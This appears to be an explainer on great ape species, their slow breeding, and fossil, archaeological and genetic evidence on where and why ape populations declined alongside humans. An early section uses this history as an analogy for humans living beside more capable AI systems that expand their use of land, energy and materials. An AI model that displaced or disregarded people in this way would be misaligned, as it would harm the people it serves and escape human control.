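# Great apes in forest refuges, their decline under human land use, and what it implies for humans beside AI

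## The great apes, their forests and the question about AI

The great apes are the closest living relatives of humans; nearer relatives, such as Neanderthals, have all died out. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas live in the tropical forests and woodlands of Africa, and orangutans live in the forests of Borneo and Sumatra. Hunting, logging and farming have sharply reduced the numbers of most great apes in recent decades. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent for what could happen to humans if machines surpass them. Whether the comparison is sound depends on how the apes survived as long as they did.

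### Seven species

Emery Thompson and Sabbi (2024), in *Evolutionary Demography of the Great Apes*, count seven species of great ape: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the western and eastern gorillas, and the Bornean, Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans. Chimpanzees have the widest range. According to Kamgang, Carme and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of in situ nest decay rate for chimpanzees*, they live in scattered populations from southern Senegal, along the forest belt north of the Congo River, to western Uganda and Tanzania. Bonobos live only south of the Congo, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Western gorillas live in the lowland forests and swamps of western equatorial Africa. Eastern gorillas live some 900 km away, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo and on the mountains it shares with Rwanda and Uganda. There are about 800 Tapanuli orangutans, which scientists recognised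 as a separate species only in 2017, and all of them live in one Sumatran forest, according to Mongabay's *top 25 most threatened primates highlighted in new report urging action* (2025).

The great apes all seem to prefer fruit, but they differ in what they do when it runs out. Gorillas can digest large amounts of leaves and stems, and the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes eat almost no fruit. Chimpanzees and bonobos split into smaller parties when food is scarce. Orangutans have the hardest time because many trees in their forests fruit together in rare bursts, with lean years between. They store fat, burn energy very slowly and mostly forage alone.

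The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. Its highest-risk category for species that still live in the wild is Critically Endangered, followed by Endangered. All three orangutan species are Critically Endangered, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026). IUCN's 2016 release *Four out of six great apes one step away from extinction* listed both gorilla species as Critically Endangered, and the chimpanzee and bonobo as Endangered. In September 2026, Mongabay's *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation* listed the eastern gorilla as Endangered, while Re:wild's *Critically endangered gorilla orphaned as a baby gives birth* still described its lowland subspecies, Grauer's gorilla, as critically endangered. Both could be right, since IUCN also assesses subspecies separately.

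A Red List category is a poor guide to how many animals remain. Western gorillas probably number in the hundreds of thousands but are Critically Endangered because they have declined so fast. Mountain gorillas, one of the two eastern subspecies, number little more than a thousand but are listed only as Endangered. According to Berggorilla's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species*, the Virunga population was growing by the 2018 reassessment and had 600 mature animals, well over the threshold of 250 for Critically Endangered, so the assessors relied on its small range instead.

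### Slow breeding and the cost of an adult's death

Female orangutans have their first infant at about fifteen and then one every seven or eight years, as van Noordwijk, Utami Atmoko and colleagues found in *The slow ape* (2018). They pooled records from seven sites on Borneo and Sumatra, each with at least ten years of observation, and used only births they could date closely. This left four first births, at an average age of 14.8 years, and sixteen complete intervals between births, averaging 7.6 years. With a looser dating rule, they had 49 intervals, averaging 7.8 years. Orangutans have the longest average interval between births on record for any mammal.

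The African apes breed slightly faster. Chimpanzees at most sites and bonobos also first give birth in their mid-teens, and gorillas at ten or eleven. *Maturation is prolonged and variable in female chimpanzees*, a study of 36 wild females of known age, puts the average first birth at 14.9 years, a year or more above earlier averages. The earlier estimates were too low because most females move to another community before they breed, and observers had known exact ages mainly for the few that stayed.

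Emery Thompson and Sabbi's chapter comes with two tables of field data, *Reproductive parameters of wild and captive great apes* and *Comparative mortality and survival data for wild great apes*. The figures for wild females run as follows, with the orangutan births from van Noordwijk and colleagues:

| Apes and site | Age at first birth (years) | Interval between births (years) | Die before maturity | Yearly deaths, ages 15–30 |
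|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutans, Borneo and Sumatra | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6% | under 2% |
| Western gorillas, several sites | about 11.5 | 5.1–5.6 | over 50%* | no figure |
| Grauer's gorillas, Kahuzi-Biega | 10.6 | 4.6 | 30%* | no figure |
| Mountain gorillas, Virunga volcanoes | 10.2 | 4.0 | 37% | 2% |
| Chimpanzees, Gombe | 14.9 | 5.6 | 59% | 5% |
| Chimpanzees, Mahale | 14.3 | 6.0 | 68%* | 1%* |
| Chimpanzees, Taï | 14.5 | 5.0 | 78% | 9% |
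| Bonobos, mainly Wamba | 14.2 | 4.8 | 52%* | 4%* |

\* Both sexes together.

The birth intervals cover only cases where the earlier infant survived, because a mother who loses a baby conceives again sooner. Many samples are small, and a single epidemic can dominate a site's record. Ebola and leopards killed many of the chimpanzees at Taï, in Ivory Coast, during the years of observation.

A rough calculation shows why adult deaths matter so much. In a steady orangutan population, 100 breeding females who each give birth every 7.6 years bear about 13 infants a year. Six or seven of these are daughters, and about six of those daughters live to breed, some fifteen years later. So about six breeding females can die each year without the population shrinking. Age, accidents and illness already kill up to two, which leaves about four deaths from all other causes. Even four is too many, because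 the calculation assumes that every female bears young on schedule until she dies and that hunters never kill the young. Three females in the records, all probably over 45, had gone 11 to 15 years without another infant. Orangutans also suckle until they are six or seven, according to *Continuous and prolonged breastfeeding in wild Bornean orangutans verified with fecal proteomics*, so a hunter who shoots a mother will often remove two animals from the forest.

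The same arithmetic applies to a single female. She replaces herself when one of her daughters grows up to breed. Half her infants are sons, so on average she needs slightly more than two births. She has her second infant at about 22 and nurses it until she is nearly 30. If she dies at 20, she misses most of her breeding years. Even without hunters, few apes live through all of those years. *Human uniqueness?*, a comparison of chimpanzees with small-scale human societies, reports that only 10% of chimpanzees lived long enough to complete their potential fertility, compared with 33% of hunter-gatherers.

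Orangutans can breed this slowly because they live long. Van Noordwijk and colleagues found that 94% of females survive to the age of first birth, more than in any other mammal observed under natural conditions. They attribute this to living in trees, which keeps predators away, and to solitary habits, which slow the spread of disease. But they warn that a species adapted to so few deaths is highly vulnerable to a crash when its habitat changes drastically. Orangutans cannot make up the loss by breeding faster. Even in zoos, with steady food and veterinary care, females give birth only about every five and a half years.

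Hunting raised the death rate among bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Adults died at about 4% a year over two decades that included spells of heavy poaching, and at about 2% a year in a quiet period. Because bonobos reproduce slowly, a difference of two percentage points can determine whether a population holds steady or dies out.

Biologists also need the generation length, the average age of parents when their young are born. Langergraber, Prüfer and colleagues (2012), in *Generation times in wild chimpanzees and gorillas suggest earlier divergence times*, calculated it from genetic tests of parentage. *Generation Length* gives their results as 24.6 years for chimpanzees and 19.3 for mountain gorillas, longer than earlier studies had assumed. Geneticists use the figure to turn differences in DNA into dates, so an error in it shifts those dates. A century spans only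 about four chimpanzee generations. A new gun or crop can spread across a region within one generation, far too quickly for natural selection to give the apes any defence.

### Niches and two kinds of refuge

A species' niche is the set of conditions and resources that support it. Ecologists distinguish the fundamental niche, which covers everywhere the species could live, from the realized niche, the part it occupies given its rivals and enemies. The two differ greatly for orangutans. Louys, Corlett and colleagues (2014) report in *Rewilding the tropics, and other conservation translocations strategies* that orangutans once ranged from South China to Java and can use degraded forest, among other habitats. Wild orangutans now occupy parts of two islands. Where apes live now is therefore weak evidence of what they need.

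Competitive exclusion is the principle that two species cannot coexist indefinitely if the same resource limits both of them in the same way. The better competitor's numbers grow until too little is left for the other, and this can happen without it attacking its rival or even noticing it. *Learning to Be an Orangutan*, a paper on the rehabilitation of orphans, applies the idea to people when it describes apes as victims of competition with their human cousins for land. The description fits well enough when a plantation replaces a forest, because the same hectare cannot hold both. Hunting is different, because a hunter who shoots a gorilla for meat is a predator, and predators can wipe out animals they don't compete with. Hunting can also take place in forest that still looks untouched from the air.

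A climatic refugium is an area whose habitat stayed suitable for a species while the climate made the surrounding land unsuitable. Gorillas probably relied on such refugia. The rainforest of central Africa shrank in the cold, dry phases of the ice ages, and many biologists think gorillas survived in patches that stayed wet enough for trees, some near the Atlantic and others along the mountains in the east. The gap between western and eastern gorillas may be a result of this shrinkage, although the large rivers of the Congo basin could account for some of it.

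A refuge from people is an area where a species persists because people seldom hunt or clear land there, whether or not it is the best habitat. The Ngogo chimpanzees of Kibale National Park in Uganda are a fair example, though Emery Thompson and Sabbi do not use the term for them. Nobody hunts them, and they live some distance from villages, which can be a source of disease. About 1% of females between 15 and 30 die each year, and life expectancy at birth is 36 years, compared with 16 at Gombe. It is hard to tell how much of this longer survival comes from the absence of people, because Ngogo also has more fruit than a neighbouring study site in the same forest. Emery Thompson and Sabbi add that the community is so large that observers may have missed some deaths.

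Such a refuge can have people in or around it, as long as they kill few apes and clear little forest. More than 74 human communities surround Mbam-Djerem National Park in Cameroon, where Kamgang and colleagues estimated that the core zone held nearly a thousand chimpanzees past weaning age.

The two kinds of refuge imply different reasons why apes have survived where they have. If climate set the boundaries, apes should have vanished wherever the forest disappeared, with or without people, and survived alongside people wherever it remained. If people set them, apes should be missing from good forest within reach of hunters and present in poorer forest beyond it, and the losses should follow the arrival of people, better weapons or new crops. Louys and colleagues attribute the decline of orangutans to habitat loss, hunting and climate change together, which is plausible but doesn't settle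 how much each contributed. Some places also fit both explanations. For example, a peat swamp stays wet through a drought, and farmers avoid it because it is wet.

### The question about AI

If great apes survived while humans did not need their land, and declined once humans did, what should humans expect when they live beside expanding AI systems? These systems would be more capable than people and would use growing amounts of land, energy and materials for their own purposes or their owners'. The comparison would apply even if the systems were not hostile, since most of the people who cleared orangutan forest wanted timber or farmland and were not hostile to orangutans.

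The answer depends on what kept the apes alive. They may have survived because people had little use for swamps, steep slopes and remote forest. Humans in the same position could count on whatever AI systems had no use for, but only until the systems found a use for it. Another possibility is restraint, where people who could have killed the apes or cleared their forest held back out of custom, law or affection. The mountain gorillas now depend on this. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) credits their recovery to decades of active conservation and warns that the gains could quickly reverse without it. If restraint was the main reason the apes survived, humans' prospects depend on whether AI systems, or the people who direct them, would have similar reasons to hold back, and for how long. The apes may also simply have been lucky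 that the climate kept their forests standing or that human populations stayed small, and humans can't plan on similar luck.

No single kind of evidence can settle which of these it was. Fossils and archaeological finds can show whether apes and people shared the same forests, which bears directly on separation. Genomes show when ape populations shrank, sometimes long before farming, but don't directly show why. Historical records date from before large-scale clearing, but exist only where someone wrote down what they saw or shot. Field surveys measure the recent decline, and population models can test whether hunting at a given rate would be enough to cause it. Comparing protected with unprotected forest comes closest to testing restraint, but governments have often put parks on land that few people wanted, so apes may survive there because of the guards or because the soil is poor.

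## Fossils and archaeology: did apes live where humans did not?

If the great apes survived because people stayed out of their forests, the remains of ancient apes and ancient people should come from different places, but some caves contained both. People were also living in West African rainforest about 150,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed there. Most of the evidence on apes comes from Asia, because orangutans left thousands of fossil teeth there and the African apes left almost none.

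### The orangutan's lost range

During the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages from 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago, several species of orangutan lived between southern China and Java. Louys and colleagues put the orangutans' northern limit at about 30°N, near the Yangtze River. When the sea fell in the cold phases, Sumatra, Java and Borneo were joined to the Asian mainland. By 12,000 years ago, orangutans remained only on Borneo and Sumatra. In *Orangutans venture out of the rainforest and into the Anthropocene* (2018), Spehar, Sheil and colleagues estimate that this remaining range was about 20% of the original.

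Orangutans and modern humans overlapped in mainland Southeast Asia for at least 30,000 years before orangutans disappeared from the region. Modern humans had arrived by 70,000 years ago at the latest. Mammal teeth from Tam Hay Marklot, a cave in northeastern Laos that contains orangutan fossils, are between 38,400 and 13,500 years old, according to *Geometric morphometrics and paleoproteomics enlighten the paleodiversity of Pongo*, a study of fossil orangutans.

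Spehar and colleagues compare two explanations for the collapse. The first is that a changing climate reduced the forest. Tropical vegetation had been retreating southwards in East Asia since the early Pleistocene. During the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age (24 to 18 ka), savanna and open woodland replaced much of the closed forest, and a strip of open country probably separated Borneo from Sumatra. Only the areas around these two islands kept enough rainforest to act as climatic refugia. When the forest spread again, the sea had risen, so orangutans could not walk back to places such as Peninsular Malaysia.

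Gibbons and macaques suffered much smaller losses in the same upheaval. Supporters of the climate explanation reply that orangutans have larger bodies and brains, need more food and prefer fruit, so long lean seasons hurt them more. They can also point to the Batu Caves in Malaysia and Punung on Java, where the vegetation became more open late in the Pleistocene and orangutans are missing from the later deposits.

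The other explanation is hunting. Orangutans are large, conspicuous and slow, and they breed too slowly to replace many adults killed by hunters. Spehar and colleagues argue that people in Southeast Asia could not hunt animals in the treetops efficiently until about 12,000 years ago, when bone points for light spears and perhaps arrows became widespread. By about the same time, the orangutan's range had shrunk to Borneo and Sumatra. Spehar and colleagues compare this collapse to that of the moas of New Zealand and the giant lemurs of Madagascar, which vanished within a thousand years of first human contact.

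That comparison is weaker than it looks, because orangutans lasted much longer. The arrival of people alone cannot have removed them from the mainland. If hunting was the main cause, something must have changed long after people arrived, such as the number of hunters or the quality of their weapons.

### Three tests of the climate explanation

Orangutans remained widespread through many earlier ice ages, although Spehar and colleagues judge that these changed the environment about as much as the last one did. The new factor in the last ice age was modern humans. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, had lived in Southeast Asia since at least 1.5 million years ago, but probably did not hunt large animals well enough to wipe them out. This is a good argument against climate as the only cause of the orangutans' decline, but it works by elimination, and a population that has recovered from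 several bad periods can still fail in the next.

Spehar and colleagues also asked whether orangutans needed closed forest. They estimated the tree cover at each fossil site from the mix of animal species there, because different species live under open and closed canopies. They found orangutans in both dense forest and more open, partly wooded country throughout the Pleistocene. If orangutans could live in open woodland, its spread during the Last Glacial Maximum is a less convincing explanation for their disappearance.

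The method can mislead, however. At Lida Ajer, a cave in the highlands of western Sumatra, it indicated mostly light tree cover. Louys, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Speleological and environmental history of Lida Ajer cave, western Sumatra*, checked this by measuring carbon isotopes in 28 mammal teeth. Plants under a closed canopy contain less of the heavy isotope carbon-13, and so do the teeth of animals that eat them. The average value at Lida Ajer was typical of closed rainforest, much like the forest on Sumatra today. Animals such as the serow probably threw off the earlier estimate. This goat-like species lives in forest on Sumatra, but its relatives elsewhere in the region use more open country. Still, two of the three orangutans tested had more carbon-13 than any modern orangutan in the comparison, which suggests that they ate a wider range of foods. This gives some independent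 support to the idea that orangutans were flexible, though their fossils may come from open country less often than the first reconstruction implied.

The third test is whether orangutans became scarcer even where they survived. Spehar and colleagues compared orangutan numbers with those of other primates, using counts of teeth and pieces of skull at 14 fossil sites and the density of living animals at 13 modern sites.

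| | Fossil sites (average specimens per site) | Modern sites (animals per km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Orangutans | 182 ± 81 | 1.8 ± 0.3 |
| Monkeys | 218 ± 28 | 48 ± 11 |
| Gibbons | 6 ± 3 | 8.8 ± 1.2 |
| Orangutans per monkey | 0.84 ± 5.23 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| Orangutans per gibbon | 30 ± 27 | 0.21 ± 0.06 |

The errors are too wide to support the face-value estimates that orangutans are now about 20 times rarer relative to monkeys, and more than 140 times rarer relative to gibbons, than in the fossil record. For monkeys, the error on the fossil ratio is six times the ratio itself.

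The fossil ratios also imply implausibly high orangutan densities. If gibbons lived at the same density in the Pleistocene as they do now, nearly nine per square kilometre, thirty orangutans for every gibbon would mean roughly 265 orangutans per square kilometre. The monkey ratio gives about 40. Wild orangutans today generally live at between one and three per square kilometre. It is hard to see how any forest could have fed so many more, so the fossil counts almost certainly overstate how common orangutans were.

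Human hunters could have caused this by bringing home the largest animals, but Spehar and colleagues point out that hunters accumulated the bones at only one of the sites. Porcupines also carry bones into caves, and they may have collected the remains of large primates more often than those of small ones. Spehar and colleagues reject this explanation too, because they think it cannot explain why orangutans declined between the Pleistocene and today while other primates did not. But a bias in the caves would affect only the fossil half of the comparison, so it could make orangutans appear to have declined relative to other primates even if they had not. The choice of sites may add to this bias, because the study included only those with more than 20 orangutan specimens, which leaves out places where orangutans were scarce. Orangutans may well have become rarer, but these ratios do not reliably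 show by how much.

### Human teeth at Lida Ajer

Eugène Dubois excavated the cave of Lida Ajer in the late 1880s while looking for a missing link between humans and apes. Much later, Hooijer examined the orangutan fossils from the cave and found that two of the teeth were human.

Nobody has dated the two human teeth directly. The usual estimate, 73 to 63 ka, comes from the deposits in the cave's main fossil chamber. Luminescence dating, which measures how long mineral grains have lain in the dark, puts the burial of the fossil-bearing rubble at about 62 ka. Uranium-series dating, which uses the known rate at which uranium decays into thorium, gives about 71 ka for the sheet of limestone that formed on top. The limestone should be younger than the rubble, not older, but the errors are large enough for the dates to be compatible.

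Dubois did not record where in the cave he found each fossil, and a sinkhole at the back of the main chamber leads to other fossil-bearing passages. If the human teeth came from there, the dates for the main chamber might not apply to them. Louys, Duval and colleagues therefore dated the sinkhole as well. Luminescence gave 66 ± 22 ka, with a large error because only 20 grains were usable. Two animal teeth gave ages of about 47 and 50–55 ka. These are minimum ages, since a tooth takes up uranium only after burial and sometimes much later. From all the dates, they conclude that the fossils from both parts of the cave most likely date from 76 to 59 ka.

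So people were probably present in closed Sumatran rainforest at about the same time as orangutans, which still live on the island some 60,000 years later. But the possible dates span 17,000 years, so these people and orangutans may never have met. Porcupines probably gathered the bones, and mudflows later moved them, so finding human and orangutan remains in the same deposit is not evidence of hunting. We also cannot tell whether the two human teeth came from a large settled population or from a few people passing through.

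### Hunted orangutans at Niah

Niah Cave in northern Borneo is the only site in Spehar and colleagues' comparison where hunters accumulated the bones. Radiocarbon dates on charcoal and uranium-series dates on bone put the first human occupation at 50,000 to 45,000 years ago. *Rare Late Pleistocene-early Holocene human mandibles from the Niah Caves (Sarawak, Borneo)* gives uranium-series dates for three human jaws. One is about 30,000 to 28,000 years old, and the other two are at least 10,500 and 9,000 years old. People used the cave until about 4,000 years ago.

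People commonly hunted orangutans towards the end of the Pleistocene, and may have begun as early as 45,000 years ago. Smith, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Oxygen isotopes in orangutan teeth reveal recent and ancient climate variation*, found too little collagen in two orangutan molars from Niah for radiocarbon dating. Uranium-series dating gave minimum ages of about 9,000 and 8,000 years. One of the molars lay below material radiocarbon-dated to about 15,000 years ago and above material dated to about 37,000 years ago. Dates for early hunting therefore depend heavily on which layer a bone came from.

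Spehar and colleagues see signs of better hunting in the later layers. Tree-living primates, including orangutans, make up about 15% of the animal remains from before 35 ka and between 23% and 49% of those from around 12 ka. The later layers also contain bone points and stingray spines, which people fitted to light spears or arrows. Better weapons would explain the increase, but so would a change in the forest. Smith and colleagues measured oxygen isotopes at roughly weekly intervals of growth along the enamel of the two fossil molars. When less rain falls, an animal's water usually contains more of the heavy isotope oxygen-18. The fossils reached 24.8 parts per thousand on the standard scale, compared with a maximum of 20.0 in three modern Bornean orangutans, which suggests a drier landscape than today's. As wetter forest returned at the end of the Pleistocene, animals adapted to the canopy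 became more common in the deposits, perhaps because hunters with the same weapons as before met more of them.

It is also uncertain whether people lacked suitable weapons until 12 ka. The review *Tropical forests in the deep human past* (Scerri, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes people in Sri Lanka who hunted monkeys and used bows and arrows by about 45 ka. Sri Lanka has no apes, and people on Borneo may not have had the same technology. But the Sri Lankan evidence shows that rainforest hunters could reach animals in the canopy tens of thousands of years before orangutans vanished from the mainland.

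The history of Niah still counts against climate as the sole cause. Pollen shows that the area shifted repeatedly between rainforest and more open vegetation over the past 50,000 years. Orangutans persisted through these shifts and disappeared only in the Holocene, the warm period that began 12,000 years ago, when the forest was becoming wetter and denser. If the climate had driven them out, they should have disappeared during a dry phase.

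Archaeologists cannot tell from the bones alone how heavily people hunted orangutans at Niah. If people killed them from 45 ka onwards, they did so for over 30,000 years before the orangutans disappeared. Either they killed very few, or animals from unhunted forest nearby kept replacing the dead. To work out the offtake, the share of a population that people kill each year, archaeologists would need to know how many orangutans lived in the forest and how many years of hunting the bones represent. Simulations suggest that an offtake of 2 to 3% would be unsustainable, so a small change in hunting could have decided whether the orangutans survived without leaving a clear trace in the cave.

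Spehar and colleagues attribute the decline to both climate and human activity. In earlier ice ages, orangutan populations shrank and broke up as the forest did, then recovered and rejoined. During and after the last ice age, people were hunting orangutans and burning forest, and most populations did not recover. This explanation fits the evidence from Niah and the orangutans' survival through earlier ice ages better than either cause alone. The timing is less convincing on Sumatra, where genetic evidence puts a steep decline at about 24 ka, at the start of the Last Glacial Maximum and 12,000 years before bone points became widespread.

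### People in Africa's forests

Researchers long assumed that people could not find enough food in rainforest unless they traded with farming neighbours. Scerri and colleagues argue that this belief led archaeologists to focus on grasslands and coasts, and that the resulting shortage of forest sites then seemed to confirm it. Fossils also preserve poorly in tropical forest. The lack of finds was therefore never good evidence that people had not lived there.

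Bété I, a site about 20 km north of Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire, is the clearest case. An Ivorian and Russian team excavated it between 1982 and 1993 and recovered more than 1,500 stone artefacts, which disappeared during the civil war of 2011. In 2020, Ben Arous, Blinkhorn and colleagues returned to the old trench, cleaned its walls and took new samples, shortly before quarrying destroyed the site. They reported their results in *Humans in Africa's wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago* (2025).

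Researchers dated the sediment in two ways. Luminescence dating of single quartz grains gave an age of 146,000 years, with an error of 9,000 years, for the level of the deepest tools, and 166,000 years for a sample further down. Electron spin resonance, which measures the radiation damage that quartz accumulates after burial, gave older dates with much larger errors, but the two methods agree within those errors. The tools are therefore about 150,000 years old. Previously, the oldest secure evidence of people in Africa's wet forests was about 18,000 years old.

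Plant remains show that forest surrounded the site. Between 82% and 96% of the phytoliths, microscopic grains of silica that form inside plants, came from trees and shrubs. Grasses produce far more phytoliths than trees do, so grass must have been scarce. The pollen came from plants of rainforest, riverside forest and swamp. One sample also contained fragments of anthers, the pollen-bearing parts of flowers, from an oil palm and a rainforest tree. These had probably fallen from plants directly overhead, so the forest must have stood at the site itself.

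People returned to the area, or remained there, until at least 12,000 years ago. Bété I disproves the idea that African rainforest kept people out. But the stone tools and pollen do not show what these people hunted, how many of them there were or whether chimpanzees lived nearby, so we cannot tell from the site whether they put any pressure on apes.

Relatives of modern humans had reached the region much earlier. Scerri and colleagues describe simple stone tools, more than 600,000 years old, from Elarmékora, a river terrace in what is now Lopé National Park in Gabon. The toolmakers lived there in a generally humid period, when the forest had probably expanded. Their presence is weak evidence about hunting by modern humans, but it makes it less likely that African apes ever had these forests to themselves.

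The chimpanzee fossil record is tiny. Wet forest preserves almost no bones, and researchers had thousands of fossils from the human lineage before they identified one from a chimpanzee. In *First fossil chimpanzee*, McBrearty and Jablonski (2005) reported the first, from the Kapthurin Formation near Lake Baringo in Kenya. The find was three teeth, according to Elhuyar's *For the first time they find the fossil of a chimpanzee*. Butler (2005), in *500,000-year-old chimpanzee fossil found*, gives their age as about 500,000 years. Geologists dated the formation radiometrically from its volcanic layers.

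The teeth come from the East African Rift Valley, well outside the woods and forests of west and central Africa where chimpanzees live now. An extinct species of *Homo* lived in the valley at the same time, and McBrearty and Jablonski conclude that the area had suitable habitat for both. So chimpanzees, like orangutans, once lived in places where they no longer do, and they shared at least one of them with a close relative of ours. No one knows when or why they disappeared from the valley. There is no evidence from the half million years between those teeth and living chimpanzees, so climate, competition and hunting all remain possible causes.

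### The emptying of the Congo rainforest

Modern humans have lived in the Congo Basin for at least 40,000 years. *Social ties in the Congo Basin*, a study of the BaYaka foragers and their neighbours, cites sites across the region that suggest continued occupation since before the Last Glacial Maximum. There may have been few of them, however. *Climatic and cultural changes in the west Congo Basin forests* describes settlements in the western forest as few and scattered in the early Holocene, with little sign that people affected the ecosystem much.

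Farming changed this. *Phylogeographic analysis of the Bantu language expansion supports a rainforest route* uses the family tree of Bantu languages to reconstruct their speakers' route, and dates their movement through the rainforest to about 4,400 years ago. Ironworking reached the west of the region around 2,800 years ago, and the number of archaeological sites rose sharply between about 2,000 and 1,600 years ago.

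After that, most of the people disappeared. Archaeologists have compiled 1,149 radiocarbon dates from 726 sites in and around the Congo rainforest and linked them to 115 pottery styles. This record shows a drop in human activity across the whole region between 400 and 600 CE, with major resettlement only centuries later. The climate was becoming wetter at the time, and a long epidemic may have contributed. Plague is one candidate because it was spreading through Europe and Asia in the sixth century and an old strain of the bacterium survives in Central Africa, but there is no direct evidence that it killed people in the Congo rainforest.

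Dated sites are an imperfect measure of population. People who move often and make little pottery are easy to miss, so some of the apparent collapse could reflect a change in how people lived. But a change in habits alone is unlikely to explain a drop across such a large area.

A stretch of the Congo Basin with few people today may have held farming villages 1,700 years ago, before the collapse. If gorillas, chimpanzees or bonobos live there now, they either survived alongside the farmers or moved back after the farmers had gone. Even two centuries with fewer people would span about eight chimpanzee generations, enough time for some recovery, but no series of dated ape bones exists to show whether this happened. Some of today's refuges may be only about 1,500 years old, and may exist because the human population collapsed.

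### Few people or few killings?

Low human density fits the pattern of orangutan survival much better than human absence does, and the record does not support the claim that apes survived only where there were no people. Orangutans held out in the forested interiors of Borneo and Sumatra, which people did not settle in significant numbers until about 12,000 years ago, and in many places until much later, according to Spehar and colleagues. In Borneo's interior, human populations remained small and scattered until iron tools began to spread inland between 1,000 and 500 years ago. People in the Kelabit Highlands, for example, were growing sago palms by 3,000 years ago but began clearing forest on a large scale for rice only about 450 years ago. Genetic estimates place the Bornean orangutan's decline between 2,000 and 200 years ago, and *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse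 in Orang-utans* favours the recent end of that range for Sabah, in the north of the island.

But the number of people does not fully explain where orangutans survived. They are missing from some apparently suitable forests in Borneo where small groups of nomadic hunter-gatherers, such as the Punan, ranged in recent centuries. Spehar and colleagues think these nomads affected orangutans more than settled rice farmers did, although they lived at low density. The nomads followed game wherever it went, while farmers hunted less and mostly around their fields. Conservationists have since released captive orangutans into some of the empty forests. At one site, reported survival after three years ranged from 27% to 90%. This suggests that the forest can support orangutans and that people had removed them, though three years is a short trial for an animal that takes fifteen years to breed.

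A forest with a few hundred people could therefore keep its orangutans while one with fewer people lost them. The outcome depended on whether people killed orangutans faster than the forest could replace them, which in turn depended on people's weapons, how they got their food, and how many of them there were. In Africa, the evidence rules out a forest empty of people but is too thin to test whether the same was true of apes there, since neither Bété I nor the Congo sites provide a record of ape numbers.

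It also leaves open whether people ever spared apes on purpose. Killings may have been rare because hunters were few, because apes high in the trees were hard to reach, or because custom forbade people to eat them. Archaeologists can estimate the number of settlements and recover some weapons. But a custom against killing apes would show up only as an absence of ape bones, and most rainforest sites have no ape bones anyway.

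## Genomes and climate models: when ape populations shrank

Rainforest soil has preserved almost no ape bones, but the DNA of living apes holds a partial record of how many ancestors they had at different times. On Borneo, it suggests that orangutans began to decline within about the past 5,000 years, long after the last ice age. In Africa, the signs of change in chimpanzees and gorillas are often much older. These dates are less certain than they look, because they depend on assumed generation lengths and mutation rates, and because a population that splits into separate groups can leave much the same genetic trace as one that shrinks.

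### How DNA records population size

Apes inherit two copies of most of their DNA, one from each parent. If we could follow both copies of a stretch of DNA back through the generations, we would eventually reach a single copy in one ancestor. Geneticists call this meeting point coalescence. The coalescent is the theory of how long it takes to reach that point.

A population of N breeding animals has 2N copies of each stretch of DNA. If the animals mate at random, the chance that two copies came from the same copy one generation earlier is 1/(2N), so on average they coalesce, or reach a common ancestor, 2N generations back. That is about 100 generations in a population of 50 and about 10,000 in a population of 5,000.

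Mutations indicate roughly how long ago these ancestors lived, because two lineages collect mutations separately after they split. If the mutation rate is μ per base pair (one letter of DNA) per generation, two copies that split t generations ago should differ in about a fraction 2μt of their letters. Since t averages 2N, the average difference is 4Nμ, so the more the copies differ, the larger the population must have been.

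Comparing many stretches of DNA can also show whether the population's size changed. Parents shuffle their DNA when they produce eggs and sperm, so each stretch has its own ancestry. Suppose a large population crashed 200 generations ago. Many pairs of copies will share an ancestor within those 200 generations, because there were few ancestors. The other pairs will trace back to the large population, where their common ancestors lived thousands of generations earlier. Geneticists therefore look for a mixture of very recent and very old common ancestors as a sign of a collapse. They also look for missing rare variants, which disappear quickly in a crash because only a few animals carried them.

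N is the effective population size, not a head count. Ferreira da Silva, Borges and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, define it as the size of an idealised population with the same genetic drift as the real one. Drift is the random change in how common each genetic variant is from one generation to the next, and it is faster in small populations. The idealised population mates at random, whereas in real populations some adults leave many young and others none. In vertebrates, the head count is typically three to ten times the effective size, according to *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans*.

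### From generations to years

Suppose two copies of a stretch of DNA one million base pairs long differ at 24 places. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues assume that chimpanzees gain 12 mutations per billion base pairs per generation. At that rate, each lineage gains 0.012 mutations per generation over the whole stretch, and the two together gain 0.024. Their common ancestor lived 24 / 0.024 = 1,000 generations ago.

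If a generation is 25 years, an ancestor 1,000 generations back lived 25,000 years ago, close to the start of the Last Glacial Maximum. If a generation is 8 years, the same DNA puts that ancestor 8,000 years ago, in the warm Holocene, when an ice age could not have caused a population decline. An error in the mutation rate has a similar effect. If the true rate were half the assumed one, the ancestor would have lived 2,000 generations ago, or 50,000 years ago with 25-year generations.

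Uncertainty about mutation rates makes it hard to date events in orangutan history. In *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans*, Sharma, Arora and colleagues (2012) compare two estimates of when the Bornean and Sumatran species separated. The estimate from nuclear genomes is about 400,000 years ago, while the one from mitochondrial DNA is between 2.3 and 5 million years ago. They think how researchers estimate mutation rates for different kinds of DNA may account for part of this gap.

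### Climatic refugia in Africa

Gorilla DNA supports the idea that apes survived the ice ages in separate patches of forest, called refugia. Anthony, Johnson-Bawe and colleagues (2007), in *The role of Pleistocene refugia and rivers in shaping gorilla genetic diversity*, compared mitochondrial and nuclear DNA from across the gorillas' range. Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mothers to their young, so it forms a simple family tree, whose main branches geneticists call haplogroups. Gorillas have four, two in the east and two in the west. Most are found in a particular region, as expected if gorillas spent long periods in separate refugia. The eastern lowland haplogroup and a western sub-branch from Gabon and Congo also show signs of population growth, which fits the idea that gorillas spread out of refugia when the forest returned after the ice age.

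The division between eastern and western gorillas is older than the Last Glacial Maximum. When Anthony and colleagues simulated a separation during that period, the results did not fit the DNA, but a separation earlier in the Pleistocene did. An earlier dry phase could still have caused the division.

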